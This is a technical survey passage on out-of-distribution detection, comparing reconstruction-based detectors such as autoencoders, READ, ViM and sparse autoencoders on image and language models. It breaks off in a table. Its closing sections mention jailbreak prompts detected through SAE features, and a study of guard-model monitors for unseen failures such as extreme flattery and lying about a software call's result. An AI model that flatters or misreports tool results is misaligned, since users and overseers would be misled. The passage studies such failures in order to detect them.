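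The digit 1 is easy to rebuild whether or not it is familiar, so a test with 1s as the only familiar class makes a detector look better than it is. Denouden and colleagues' networks trained on 1s separated them from all other digits with an AUROC of at least 99.8% at every code length, even 798. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* reports an AUROC of 13% when the 1s were held out of training.

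Some networks rebuild blurred images better than clean ones because blurring removes detail. Yamaç and colleagues also tested a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the code during training and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. Its typical pixel error was about 4.2% of the pixel range on clean photographs and 1.4% on the most strongly blurred ones. Its AUROC averaged 13% over seven blur tests. This network could rebuild broad shapes but not fine texture, so its error fell when blurring removed the texture.

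Correcting reconstruction error for image complexity should help if the network loses a larger share of the detail in unfamiliar images. Suppose familiar photographs have 100 units of detail and the network loses 20% of it, while unfamiliar street numbers have 25 units and the network loses 40%. The errors are 20 and 10, so the street numbers look more familiar than the photographs. Dividing each error by the amount of detail gives 0.2 for the photographs and 0.4 for the street numbers, which correctly ranks the street numbers as less familiar. Li and colleagues made a rough correction of this kind for digits by dividing by the length of the image vector.

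Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed a more general correction in 2020 for generative models that assign a probability to each image. These models have the same problem, and one of them, PixelCNN++, had an AUROC of only 7% for street numbers after training on CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues found that the models tend to give simpler images higher probabilities. They measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression and subtracted that size from the model's score.

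The correction takes little compute and no retraining, but it depends on the measure of complexity, and an image's file size does not necessarily match how hard the image is for a particular decoder to reconstruct. It may also overcorrect. A familiar photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky has little detail, so dividing the error by a measure of that detail makes even a small error look large.

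The normalised autoencoder instead deals with simple images during training. Its loss raises the reconstruction errors of samples, which tend to include plain, smooth images because decoders can easily produce them. In the table, this raised the AUROCs for the worst failures to above 90%.

### Comparison with other detectors

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares an autoencoder with seven other detectors on a task without images. A trained agent lands a simulated spacecraft using eight measurements, such as position, speed and tilt. The benchmark introduces nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics.

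In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the autoencoder ranked fifth, with an average AUROC of 70.5%. The best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action, averaged 87.4%. The autoencoder was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. A threshold that caught 95% of faulty moments would also have flagged 67% of normal ones on average.

Outlier reconstruction is only part of the reason. One fault delays the sensor readings by a few steps, so every reading is a state from normal operation that arrives at the wrong time. A detector that examines each state separately can't catch this, however well it has learned the familiar states. Two simpler detectors that don't reconstruct their inputs scored close to the autoencoder. An estimate of how common each state is averaged 73.0%, slightly above the autoencoder, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 64.9%, slightly below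 it. The benchmark uses a single environment and 20 faulty episodes for each fault, so these small differences may not hold elsewhere.

### Networks that also classify

All of these causes can also affect a classifier with a decoder, but adding labels changes how much each of them matters.

A classifier's features usually contain far more than 16 numbers, so they can hold enough detail for the decoder to copy the input. How much detail they retain depends on the layer. A decoder attached to an early layer is more likely to rebuild unfamiliar images well, while one attached to a late layer may rebuild even familiar images poorly.

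The classification head can help detect unfamiliar inputs that fall in the gaps between groups in the code. Training pushes the classes apart, so an input between two of them will often get a low maximum softmax probability, even if the decoder rebuilds it well. It also helps to rebuild the input from only the predicted class's part of the code, as capsule networks do.

The classification head helps less with extrapolation. A classifier would probably be very confident about an image equivalent to $(0, 40, 0)$, which the linear network also copied perfectly, so neither confidence nor reconstruction error would flag it. A distance measured within the code would flag it, and the labels remove the main weakness of Denouden and colleagues' version of that distance because they allow a separate average for each class. CROSR already measures distance this way.

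For simple images, the classifier's head may detect unfamiliar inputs better than reconstruction error does. The softmax baseline already averaged 89% for Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier. Simply adding the error of an autoencoder that scores 17.5% on street numbers could make such a system worse.

Published results suggest that outlier reconstruction is less of a problem in jointly trained networks, at least on digits. MLOSR reached an AUROC of 99% with six familiar digits and four unfamiliar ones. Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoders reached 87% to 89% with three familiar digits, which should be easier because the network has fewer parts to combine. But the networks, losses and splits all differed, so training with labels may not explain the gap.

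Training length is another possible explanation. In the CMS experiment, the plain autoencoder's AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 50% as the network got better at reconstructing familiar jets. Oza and Patel stopped training MLOSR when its reconstruction loss was "sufficiently small", which could have been before a similar decline. Training the same network with and without its classification head, and recording the AUROC after every pass through the data, would separate the effect of the labels from that of stopping early.

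## Measuring the error in the classifier's features instead of in pixels

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether an image and its reconstruction show the same thing. Some detectors therefore measure the reconstruction error in the classifier's features, the values in its last hidden layer, which depend more on what the image shows. But a classifier discards much of the information it doesn't need to tell its classes apart, and an error measured in its features misses any differences in the discarded information.

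### Passing the reconstruction through the classifier

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *READ*, train a classifier and an autoencoder separately on the same images. At test time, the autoencoder rebuilds the input $x$ as $\hat{x}$. Both images then go through the classifier as far as its last hidden layer, which gives the feature vectors $z$ and $\hat{z}$. Their score is the sum of two squared Mahalanobis distances:

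$$\min_i\,(z-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_i)\;+\;\lambda\,(z-\hat{z})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat{z})$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average feature vector of class $i$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. The first term is the distance from the input to the nearest class, and the second is the distance from the input to its reconstruction. (The signs in the paper's formulas conflict. As written here, a higher score means a less familiar input.)

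READ includes the weight $\lambda$ because simple images are easy to rebuild. Like Serrà and colleagues, READ measures an image's complexity by its compressed file size. If this size falls within the range for training images, excluding the simplest and most complex 5%, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Otherwise it is 1. READ therefore halves the error of a typical photograph, but not that of a street number that compresses unusually well. This can't help with an unfamiliar image of ordinary complexity, because READ halves its error too.

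Measuring the error in the classifier's features can hide an input that pixel error would catch. In the linear example, suppose the classifier's only feature is input two, which determines the label, and a separate autoencoder keeps inputs one and two. The autoencoder rebuilds $(0, 0, 3)$ as $(0, 0, 0)$, with a pixel error of 9. But the classifier's feature is 0 for both, and 0 is also the average feature, so the input gets the lowest possible score. The input $(40, 0, 0)$ gets the same score for the same reason.

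### Where the 9.8 points come from

Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested each on nine OOD datasets. They treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, READ's average FPR95 was 28.5%. The best earlier method was the energy score, $\ln\sum_i e^{l_i}$, which is usually close to the largest of the logits $l_i$. Its average FPR95 was 38.3%, so READ's gain was 9.8 points, as the paper's abstract reports. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the gain over the best earlier method was 4.0 points.

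READ's results varied widely across the nine datasets. On seven of them, including street numbers, textures and several sets of shrunken photographs, READ accepted an average of 15% of unfamiliar images and the energy score 36%. On the other two, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographs of places, READ accepted 76%, the energy score 46% and the maximum softmax probability 62%. CIFAR-100 is the closest of the nine to a test of new classes from the same source. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, READ accepted 95% of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's errors on images like these have much the same distribution as its errors on familiar ones.

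Their ablations, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, separate the parts of the score.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest class | 46.3 | 90.2 |
| Reconstruction error in the features | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| Sum of the two | 37.6 | 90.8 |
| Sum, adjusted for complexity | 33.3 | 92.3 |
| Sum, with input perturbation | 29.9 | 92.7 |
| Sum, with both | 28.5 | 93.4 |

*In percent, averaged over nine OOD datasets.*

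Adding the reconstruction error to the class distance lowered the FPR95 by 8.7 points but raised the AUROC by only 0.6. The sum alone was only 0.7 points better than the energy score, so most of the reported 9.8 points depends on the two additions, input perturbation and the complexity adjustment. Input perturbation, a technique from an earlier detector, changes each pixel slightly according to the gradient of the score and rescores the image, which tends to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. The paper credits the complexity adjustment with 5.6 points, but its table shows 4.3, or 1.4 once perturbation is in use. The paper doesn't report a result for the class distance with perturbation but without reconstruction, which would show how much the autoencoder contributes to the final system.

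In a second version of READ, Jiang and colleagues retrained the classifier so that its outputs depended on the distance to a learned centre for each class. The class distance alone then had an FPR95 of 13.7%, and adding the reconstruction error reduced it only to 12.4%. An autoencoder seems to add much less when the classifier's features already suit the distance measure. Retraining lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.8% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100.

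### Rebuilding the features themselves

In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) freezes a trained classifier and trains a small autoencoder to reconstruct its feature vectors $v$ instead of the image. The encoder is a matrix $W$ with one output per class, followed by a softmax, and Zhou trains it with both the classification loss and the reconstruction errors. The softmax keeps every code within a small, known region, and the codes of familiar inputs gather near its corners, where one class has almost all the probability. This is meant to prevent outlier reconstruction, which can happen when a code is far from all familiar ones.

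So short a code loses too much for one decoder to restore in a single step, so Zhou uses two. $D_1$ rebuilds the features from $Wv$, and $D_2$ rebuilds $Wv$ from the softmax probabilities $p$. The score, which is high for familiar inputs, is a product of three factors:

$$\Phi_0\big(p_{\max}\big)\cdot\Psi_1\!\left(\frac{\lVert v-D_1(Wv)\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)\cdot\Psi_2\!\left(\frac{\lVert Wv-T\,D_2(p)\rVert}{\lVert Wv\rVert}\right)$$

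$\Phi_0$ uses a fitted bell curve to estimate the share of familiar validation images with a lower top probability, and $\Psi_1$ and $\Psi_2$ use fitted bell curves to estimate the shares with larger errors. The softmax divides $Wv$ by a temperature $T$ of 100. At such a high temperature, $p_{\max}$ mostly reflects how far the largest value of $Wv$ is above the average. A softmax loses only the overall level of its inputs, so the error of $D_2$ should mainly show whether that level is normal for the probabilities.

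Dividing each error by the length of the feature vector is essential. Unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, so their errors can be small even when the decoder rebuilds them badly. Zhou started from an earlier autoencoder whose pixel error had an AUROC of 70% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and cropped photographs of scenes as the OOD images. Rebuilding the features instead of the pixels lowered the AUROC to 7.5%, and dividing the error by the feature length then raised it to 98.1%. The softmax code and the second decoder added only another 0.9 points, but they added 3.2 points on a harder set of shrunken photographs.

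The paper's abstract reports an FPR95 of 0.2% on one dataset, from a version whose AUROC on the same images was 91.3%. These figures can't both be right, because an ROC curve never falls, and so an FPR95 of 0.2% implies an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.998$, or about 94.8%. The version in the main results widens the fitted bell curves so that fewer scores become zero, and its FPR95 of 1.5% and AUROC of 99.4% are compatible.

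The method also lowers the classifier's accuracy, contrary to the abstract. Fitting the detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but Zhou trains that classifier without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, to make it more confident on familiar images. This lowered a DenseNet's accuracy from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 72% on CIFAR-100, and a Wide-ResNet's by about one percentage point on each. All the OOD images came from other datasets of photographs, so the high scores are weak evidence that the method can detect new classes from the same source.

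### A linear reconstruction error that needs no training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, go back to PCA but apply it to the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet. They first shift the feature vectors so that a vector of zeros gives logits of zero. They then find the $D$ directions with the largest eigenvalues, the columns of a matrix $V$, and calculate the part of a feature vector $z$ that lies outside them. The length of that part, the residual, is the square root of a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error. Their score is equivalent to

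$$\alpha\,\lVert z-VV^{\top}z\rVert\;-\;\ln\sum_i e^{l_i}$$

The second term is the energy score. The constant $\alpha$ is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. The name, short for "virtual-logit matching", comes from treating the scaled residual as the logit of an extra, unfamiliar class.

The residual ignores the classes and, like any PCA error, distance along the kept directions, while the energy score depends only on the logits. The main network has more features than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so some changes to the features leave every logit the same. ViM can detect these changes if they lie outside the kept directions. But if an unfamiliar image has large features along a kept direction that raises a logit, the residual stays at zero and the energy score makes the image look even more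 familiar.

| OOD images | Softmax | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.2 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Textures | 79.8 | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| iNaturalist | 87.9 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 57.1 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |

*AUROC in percent for BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.*

OpenImage-O is a varied set of 17,632 photographs that people checked individually, and iNaturalist contains photographs of species. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they fool detectors, which may partly explain the low softmax score. The residual works excellently on textures but worse than the softmax baseline on species, which is consistent with the residual's average length of 8.2 for textures and 4.7 for species. Two of the eight other detectors that Wang and colleagues tested beat ViM on iNaturalist, but ViM had the highest average over the four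 datasets, at 90.9%.

These results come from large photographs, unlike READ's, and ViM needs neither a decoder nor any training. It adds about as much computation as the classifier's last layer. Wang and colleagues note that the score can be only as good as the original network's features. This limit also applies to READ and to Zhou's method.

### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

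*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limit is fatal. Training a classifier on cats and dogs doesn't push it to learn the features that distinguish an aeroplane from both. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other. Feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual and logit-based scores measure whether the label is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different source.

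They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs. READ would probably have the same problem. Its autoencoder might turn a dog into something more like a cat, but the two images would have almost the same features in a classifier that doesn't separate cats from dogs.

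To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD images using the features of ImageNet networks. They call it an oracle because it learns from labeled OOD examples, which a real detector doesn't have. On hard OOD datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups, and Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible. That claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear oracle might separate more of the images. But a detector that has never seen an OOD example is unlikely to do better than the linear oracle.

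They also found that irrelevant features made detection worse. When they used OOD examples to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for one OOD dataset reduced performance on others, so they can't be chosen in advance.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, which makes the first problem look worse. Late in training, the variation within each class disappears, and the averages of the $C$ classes span only $C-1$ dimensions. A fully collapsed cat-dog classifier would map every training image to one of two points. ViM's residual would detect an unfamiliar image that landed elsewhere, but nothing in the training ensures that it will land elsewhere.

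Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a related result about training sets from a single domain, such as medical images. They assume that training finds a code $z$ that is sufficient to predict the label $y$ and minimises

$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises everything that the code retains about the input, and the second rewards what it retains about the label. Features that identify the domain but don't help to predict the label add to the penalty and earn no reward, so the best code contains none of them. Real networks don't compress their inputs this completely, as the paper acknowledges. Still, detectors using networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits, which look nothing like a medical image. That is poor under either definition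 of "positive".

### Does a reconstruction term help?

A reconstruction term works against this kind of loss, but the encoder only has to keep details that vary within the training data. If every training image is an X-ray, the decoder can learn what X-rays have in common and add it to every reconstruction, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The code for a photograph of a street might then look ordinary, but the photograph's pixel error would probably be large because the decoder would return something like an X-ray. In this case, measuring the error in pixels is better than measuring it in features.

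Dogs are a different case because pictures of cats vary in pose, colour and ear shape, so a code good enough to rebuild cats would hold more of what distinguishes a dog. This should help scores based on the features, but it should also help the decoder rebuild dogs, which makes the pixel error less useful. Much of what the reconstruction term preserves, such as lighting and background, will be irrelevant to the difference between cats and dogs, so the term may replace one of the problems that Li and colleagues describe with the other.

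Few experiments test this directly. In one, the CROSR comparison, joint training alone helped on digits but not with a plain network on CIFAR-10. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tests a design called MIR, which attaches a decoder to the classifier during training for this reason. MIR fits a bell curve to the features of each class and flags images whose features are improbable, ignoring the reconstruction error at test time.

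For a network trained on CIFAR-10, MIR had an AUROC of 92% on street numbers and 84% on CIFAR-100. The results don't include a version without the decoder, so the closest comparison is DDU, which also fits a bell curve to each class but, instead of adding a decoder, limits how much each layer can stretch distances. DDU reached only 66% and 64%. This suggests that the decoder preserved something useful, although the two methods differ in other ways. SNGP, which uses neither bell curves nor a decoder, did slightly better than MIR on both datasets.

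Postels and colleagues trained small networks on digits with different weights on the reconstruction term and tested them on rotated digits. The heavier the weight, the better the score separated correct predictions from mistakes, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For the three methods that constrain distances, the same correlation ranged from −0.83 to 0.61. They report a similar pattern for OOD detection. This is the best evidence that the reconstruction term itself has an effect, although it comes from experiments on digits.

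The term cost almost nothing in accuracy.

| Task | Plain network | With a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Labeling the pixels of street photographs | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Labeling the pixels of simulated street scenes | 42.2 | 41.2 |

*Accuracy in percent for the first two rows, and average overlap between the predicted and true regions for the others.*

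Training took about 18% longer per image. Postels and colleagues chose the weight with the lowest validation loss, which rules out weights heavy enough to do much harm. A weight that preserved most of what Li and colleagues find missing might do more harm.

MIR was also poor at identifying the classifier's mistakes. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images and both kinds of street scene, it separated correct from incorrect predictions less well than the uncertainty of a plain softmax did.

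The choice of layer may matter as much as the decoder. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020), which introduced MIR, reports strong OOD detection from the early layers of a ResNet, where less information has probably been discarded. Yang and colleagues doubt that any extra loss is enough, because the classification loss tends to override it when the two conflict. They did not test a reconstruction loss, but they did test a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images apart. They instead add a second, pretrained network that checks whether an image belongs to the right domain before the classifier's detector examines it. The pretrained network rejected other domains very well, with an FPR95 of 0.9%, but was poor at rejecting new classes within the domain, at 79.7%.

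A more decisive experiment would be to train the classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks several times, each with a different weight on a reconstruction term, and measure how well an oracle could separate cats from dogs in each case. Li and colleagues did not include a reconstruction term among the remedies they tested.

### Large image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Zhou tested their methods on full-size ImageNet photographs, so ViM is the only one of the three methods with a record on large benchmarks, and that record has weakened. Li and colleagues found that ViM did well on textures but did not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability or the Mahalanobis distance elsewhere. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000, ViM improved on the Mahalanobis distance for ResNets, but the improvement was negligible or negative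 for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

Reconstructing whole images did not solve the problem at this scale either. Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of textures and used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to remove it. The model often rebuilt the pictures accurately, although it had not trained on them. Its training loss, which measures how well it removes noise, detected textures very poorly but iNaturalist images fairly well. ViM's residual showed the opposite pattern, so a method's rank can depend heavily on which OOD datasets a benchmark includes.

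The choice of network now matters more than the choice of score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing BiT with a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 77% to 89%. With the transformer, ViM reached 96.2%, only slightly above the Mahalanobis distance at 96.0%. Li and colleagues found that the maximum logit wrongly classified 80% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar when the network was a ResNet-50, and 45% when it was a very large transformer pretrained on internet images. Even for that transformer, the oracle's error was above 5%.

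Recent detectors rely mainly on such features and on the geometry of the classes. For example, one detector in *Beyond the Class Subspace* scores an image by the length of its feature vector and by how well that vector lines up with the weights of the predicted class. The linear residual still takes little compute to add to a logit-based score, and it is most useful where unfamiliar inputs are likely to resemble textures more than new species.

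## Rebuilding the internal activations of language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use reconstruction to detect unfamiliar text. They train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the internal activations of a finished, frozen language model. The two networks aren't trained together, so the reconstruction loss can't change what the language model retains about its input. Zhou's image detector also rebuilt the features of a frozen network, but its code was much shorter than those features, whereas an SAE's code is much longer than the activations it rebuilds.

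### A long code with few active features

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. It represents each token as a vector, which every layer updates. The SAE takes the vector $x$ of one token after a chosen layer and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

Each number in the code $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $D$, which has length 1, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. In the smaller of the two models that Suresh and colleagues examined, $x$ has 512 values and $z$ has 4,096 (an appendix lists 2,048). A code this long could easily copy any input, so the training loss charges for using it:

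$$\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The penalty leaves most features at zero for any one token. It also makes the reconstruction slightly too weak. If $x$ lies along one feature's direction with strength $a$, the loss is lowest at $z = a-\lambda/2$, which leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$. If several perpendicular features are active, each adds that amount, so the reconstruction error grows with the number of active features even if those features describe the input perfectly.

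### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues expect an unfamiliar input to need more features, to have a larger reconstruction error, or both. Their energy score, which is unrelated to the energy score computed from a classifier's logits, adds the two:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. An error equal to $s$ adds 1 to the score. A feature of strength 1 adds about 4.6 if it is active on 1% of training examples, but 0.85 if it is active on 30%.

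If features fired independently, the negative log-probability of a particular set of active features would be a constant plus the sum of $\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$ over those features. The energy score multiplies each of these logarithms by the feature's strength, so it is not exactly a log-probability.

The penalty on active features can catch unfamiliar inputs that reconstruction error misses. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each of ten classes, each feature fires on 10% of the training examples, and a familiar input activates one feature at strength 3. The penalty is then about 6.6 for a familiar input, 13.2 for an input that combines two classes at strength 3 each, and 88 for an input with strength 40 along a single feature. The linear decoder could reconstruct all three inputs well.

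However, a feature that fires on more than half of the training examples lowers the score instead of raising it. If it fires on 90% of them, each unit of strength lowers the score by 2.2, so an input that activates the feature extremely strongly would look exceptionally familiar. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) lists very frequently active features among the known problems of SAEs, so this could happen in practice.

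### Typos in simple stories

Large language models train on so much text that it is hard to find any that is certainly unfamiliar to them. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. These stories should contain almost no typos. They also trained the SAE on this collection, so the same kinds of text were familiar to both networks.

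They then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing a letter's case. Each word had at most one typo, and no typo changed a word's length. The model reads one character at a time, so the number of tokens also stayed the same.

The number of different features active in a passage grew almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, the model's sixth-layer activations used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. The average energy score rose from 527.9 on clean stories to 568.7 when half the words had typos. It was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, so the score also responds to style.

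An appendix compares how well three scores separate clean passages from misspelled ones.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2 | 98.2 |
| Entropy | 57.3 | 78.4 |

*AUROC in percent.*

When 80% of words had typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average caught 99.8% of the misspelled passages and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. Detection was much less reliable when 20% of words had typos, with an AUROC of 81.5%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean passages would catch only about 35% of these misspelled ones.

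Typos in most words are also easy to detect by other means. A list of the words in TinyStories would probably have worked well, because a swapped letter usually produces a word that is not on the list. Consistent with this, the earliest and sixth layers almost always gave the same result for whether a passage was unfamiliar (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the signal is already there before the model has done much processing.

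Three more SAEs with different starting weights gave nearly identical results, although such SAEs usually learn different features. The score therefore doesn't seem to depend on any particular set of features, and it may not even need meaningful ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that simple baselines match fully trained SAEs on real activations, and that SAEs can reconstruct synthetic data well without recovering the features that generated it. Computing the energy score with one of those baselines would show whether detection depends on the SAE having learned real concepts.

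### How much comes from reconstruction error

Suresh and colleagues report that typos raise both the reconstruction error and the number of active features, but they give no AUROC for either alone. Their averages suggest that the error contributes very little to the score. The median error adds 1 by definition, while the average score on clean text is 527.9. Unless a few errors are enormous, the term for active features makes up more than 99% of the total. To account for the whole 40.8-point rise at 50% typos, the error would have to grow from about 1 to about 42 times the training median.

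They write that the formula puts both terms on a similar scale, but it divides only the error by a typical value. If every activation were ten times as large, and the penalty $\lambda$ grew to match, the first term would stay the same and the second would be ten times as large, so the balance between them depends on the scale of the model's activations. Dividing the second term by its own median would fix this.

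The high AUROCs are therefore evidence for an SAE-based detector, but little evidence for reconstruction error itself. Most of the detection performance comes from the latent code, as it did in CROSR.

### Tests on a larger model

Suresh and colleagues used a ready-made SAE with 65,536 features, attached to layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They added typos to the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in only 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose as they added typos, by up to 10.2% on a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised.

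Some of that rise may come from how Llama splits text into tokens rather than from unfamiliar concepts. Its tokens are often whole words, but a misspelled word usually splits into several, which gives more opportunities for different features to fire. The small model's single-character tokens ruled out this effect.

The average energy score of TinyStories passages rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos. The scores of clean and misspelled text overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos. The paper reports no AUROC for this test. Accuracy fell at 5% typos, but even the small model's score was unreliable at 20%, so the score may miss text that makes the model's answers considerably worse.

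Prompts written to defeat the model's safety training were another kind of OOD input. A detector based on the number of extra features distinguished successful prompts from failed ones with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The test did not require it to distinguish either kind from ordinary prompts.

### Counting features alone

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, tested the number of active features without the reconstruction error. They used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, and 70,000 short sequences of each kind of text.

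| Text | GPT-2 Small, average | GPT-2 Small, highest | Gemma-2B, average | Gemma-2B, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0 | 165 | 60.3 | 237 |
| Computer code | 60.0 | 203 | 64.3 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 | 419 | 78.3 | 3,840 |

*Number of active features.*

The averages rise in the expected order, but the counts vary a lot within each kind of text. If the counts were normally distributed with the reported standard deviations, GPT-2's would have an AUROC of about 62% for detecting code and about 82% for random tokens, and Gemma's would have an AUROC of about 56% for code. Averaging the counts over longer passages should improve detection.

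Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest flagging any input with more than 500 active features, which they say would catch all "sparsity violations" with almost no false alarms. The rule catches every violation by definition, because a violation is a count above 500. It would flag nothing in the GPT-2 data, where counts reach only 419 even on random tokens. For Gemma, the reported average and standard deviation imply that at most about 5% of the counts on random tokens can exceed 500.

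They also measured the reconstruction error by how much the loss on the next token changed when they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. For Gemma, the average change was 0.50 bits on English and only 0.14 bits on random tokens, so a detector based on this change would rank random tokens as more familiar than English.

On random tokens, Gemma's loss was close to its maximum with or without the SAE, so it could barely change, however bad the reconstruction was. The maximum is 18.97 bits, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction with a uniform one, and the measured loss was 18.78. They explain the small change by saying that the model guesses uniformly in both cases, but uniform guessing would give a loss of 17.97 bits, so the model was confidently wrong. An error measured directly in the activations would not have this ceiling.

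### Sparse codes in image classifiers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, drop the reconstruction error altogether. Their method, SAID, trains SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and then discards the decoders. For a new image, it takes the sparse code at each layer and calculates its cosine similarity to the average code of the predicted class:

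$$\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}$$

Here $z_l$ is the code at layer $l$ and $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ is the average code of the predicted class $\hat{c}$. The score is the average over the layers, and a low value means the image is unfamiliar. These SAEs keep a fixed number of features active for every input, so only the pattern of active features, not their number, can indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

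The tests of SAID used two ImageNet classifiers and eight OOD datasets that contain new content. With a vision transformer, SAID's average AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven baselines. With ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, it was 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for the best baseline.

Most of SAID's lead with the transformer comes from images that look quite unlike ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, clothes and medical images, SAID averages 98.3%, compared with 91.6% for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. On the four sets of photographs of new classes, the two are almost equal, at 87.3% and 87.0%. With ResNet-50, SAID did worse than the maximum logit on the hardest of those sets, reaching 64.3% compared with 72.5%.

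Using several layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset, because earlier layers contained differences that the final layer had lost. This gain does not require the sparse codes, since a nearest-neighbour detector improved even more with the extra layers, including when it used the raw activations. SAID was still more accurate overall.

SAID can help explain an alarm to an operator, who would learn much less from a large pixel error. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe each feature based on the training images that activated it most strongly. The descriptions of active features matched familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones.

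### Do such scores catch alignment failures?

The scores described so far detect unfamiliar inputs, but the operator of a language model mostly wants to catch bad behaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs helps with this. They did not test an SAE or any other reconstruction-based score, so their results apply only to unfamiliarity detection in general.

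Feng and colleagues start with a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Such a classifier may fail on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. Since existing guard models have trained on vast safety datasets, they trained their own on a restricted set and tested it on seven kinds of failure left out of that set, such as extreme flattery, insecure code and lying about the result of a software call. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

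| Monitor | Failures caught | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| With perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
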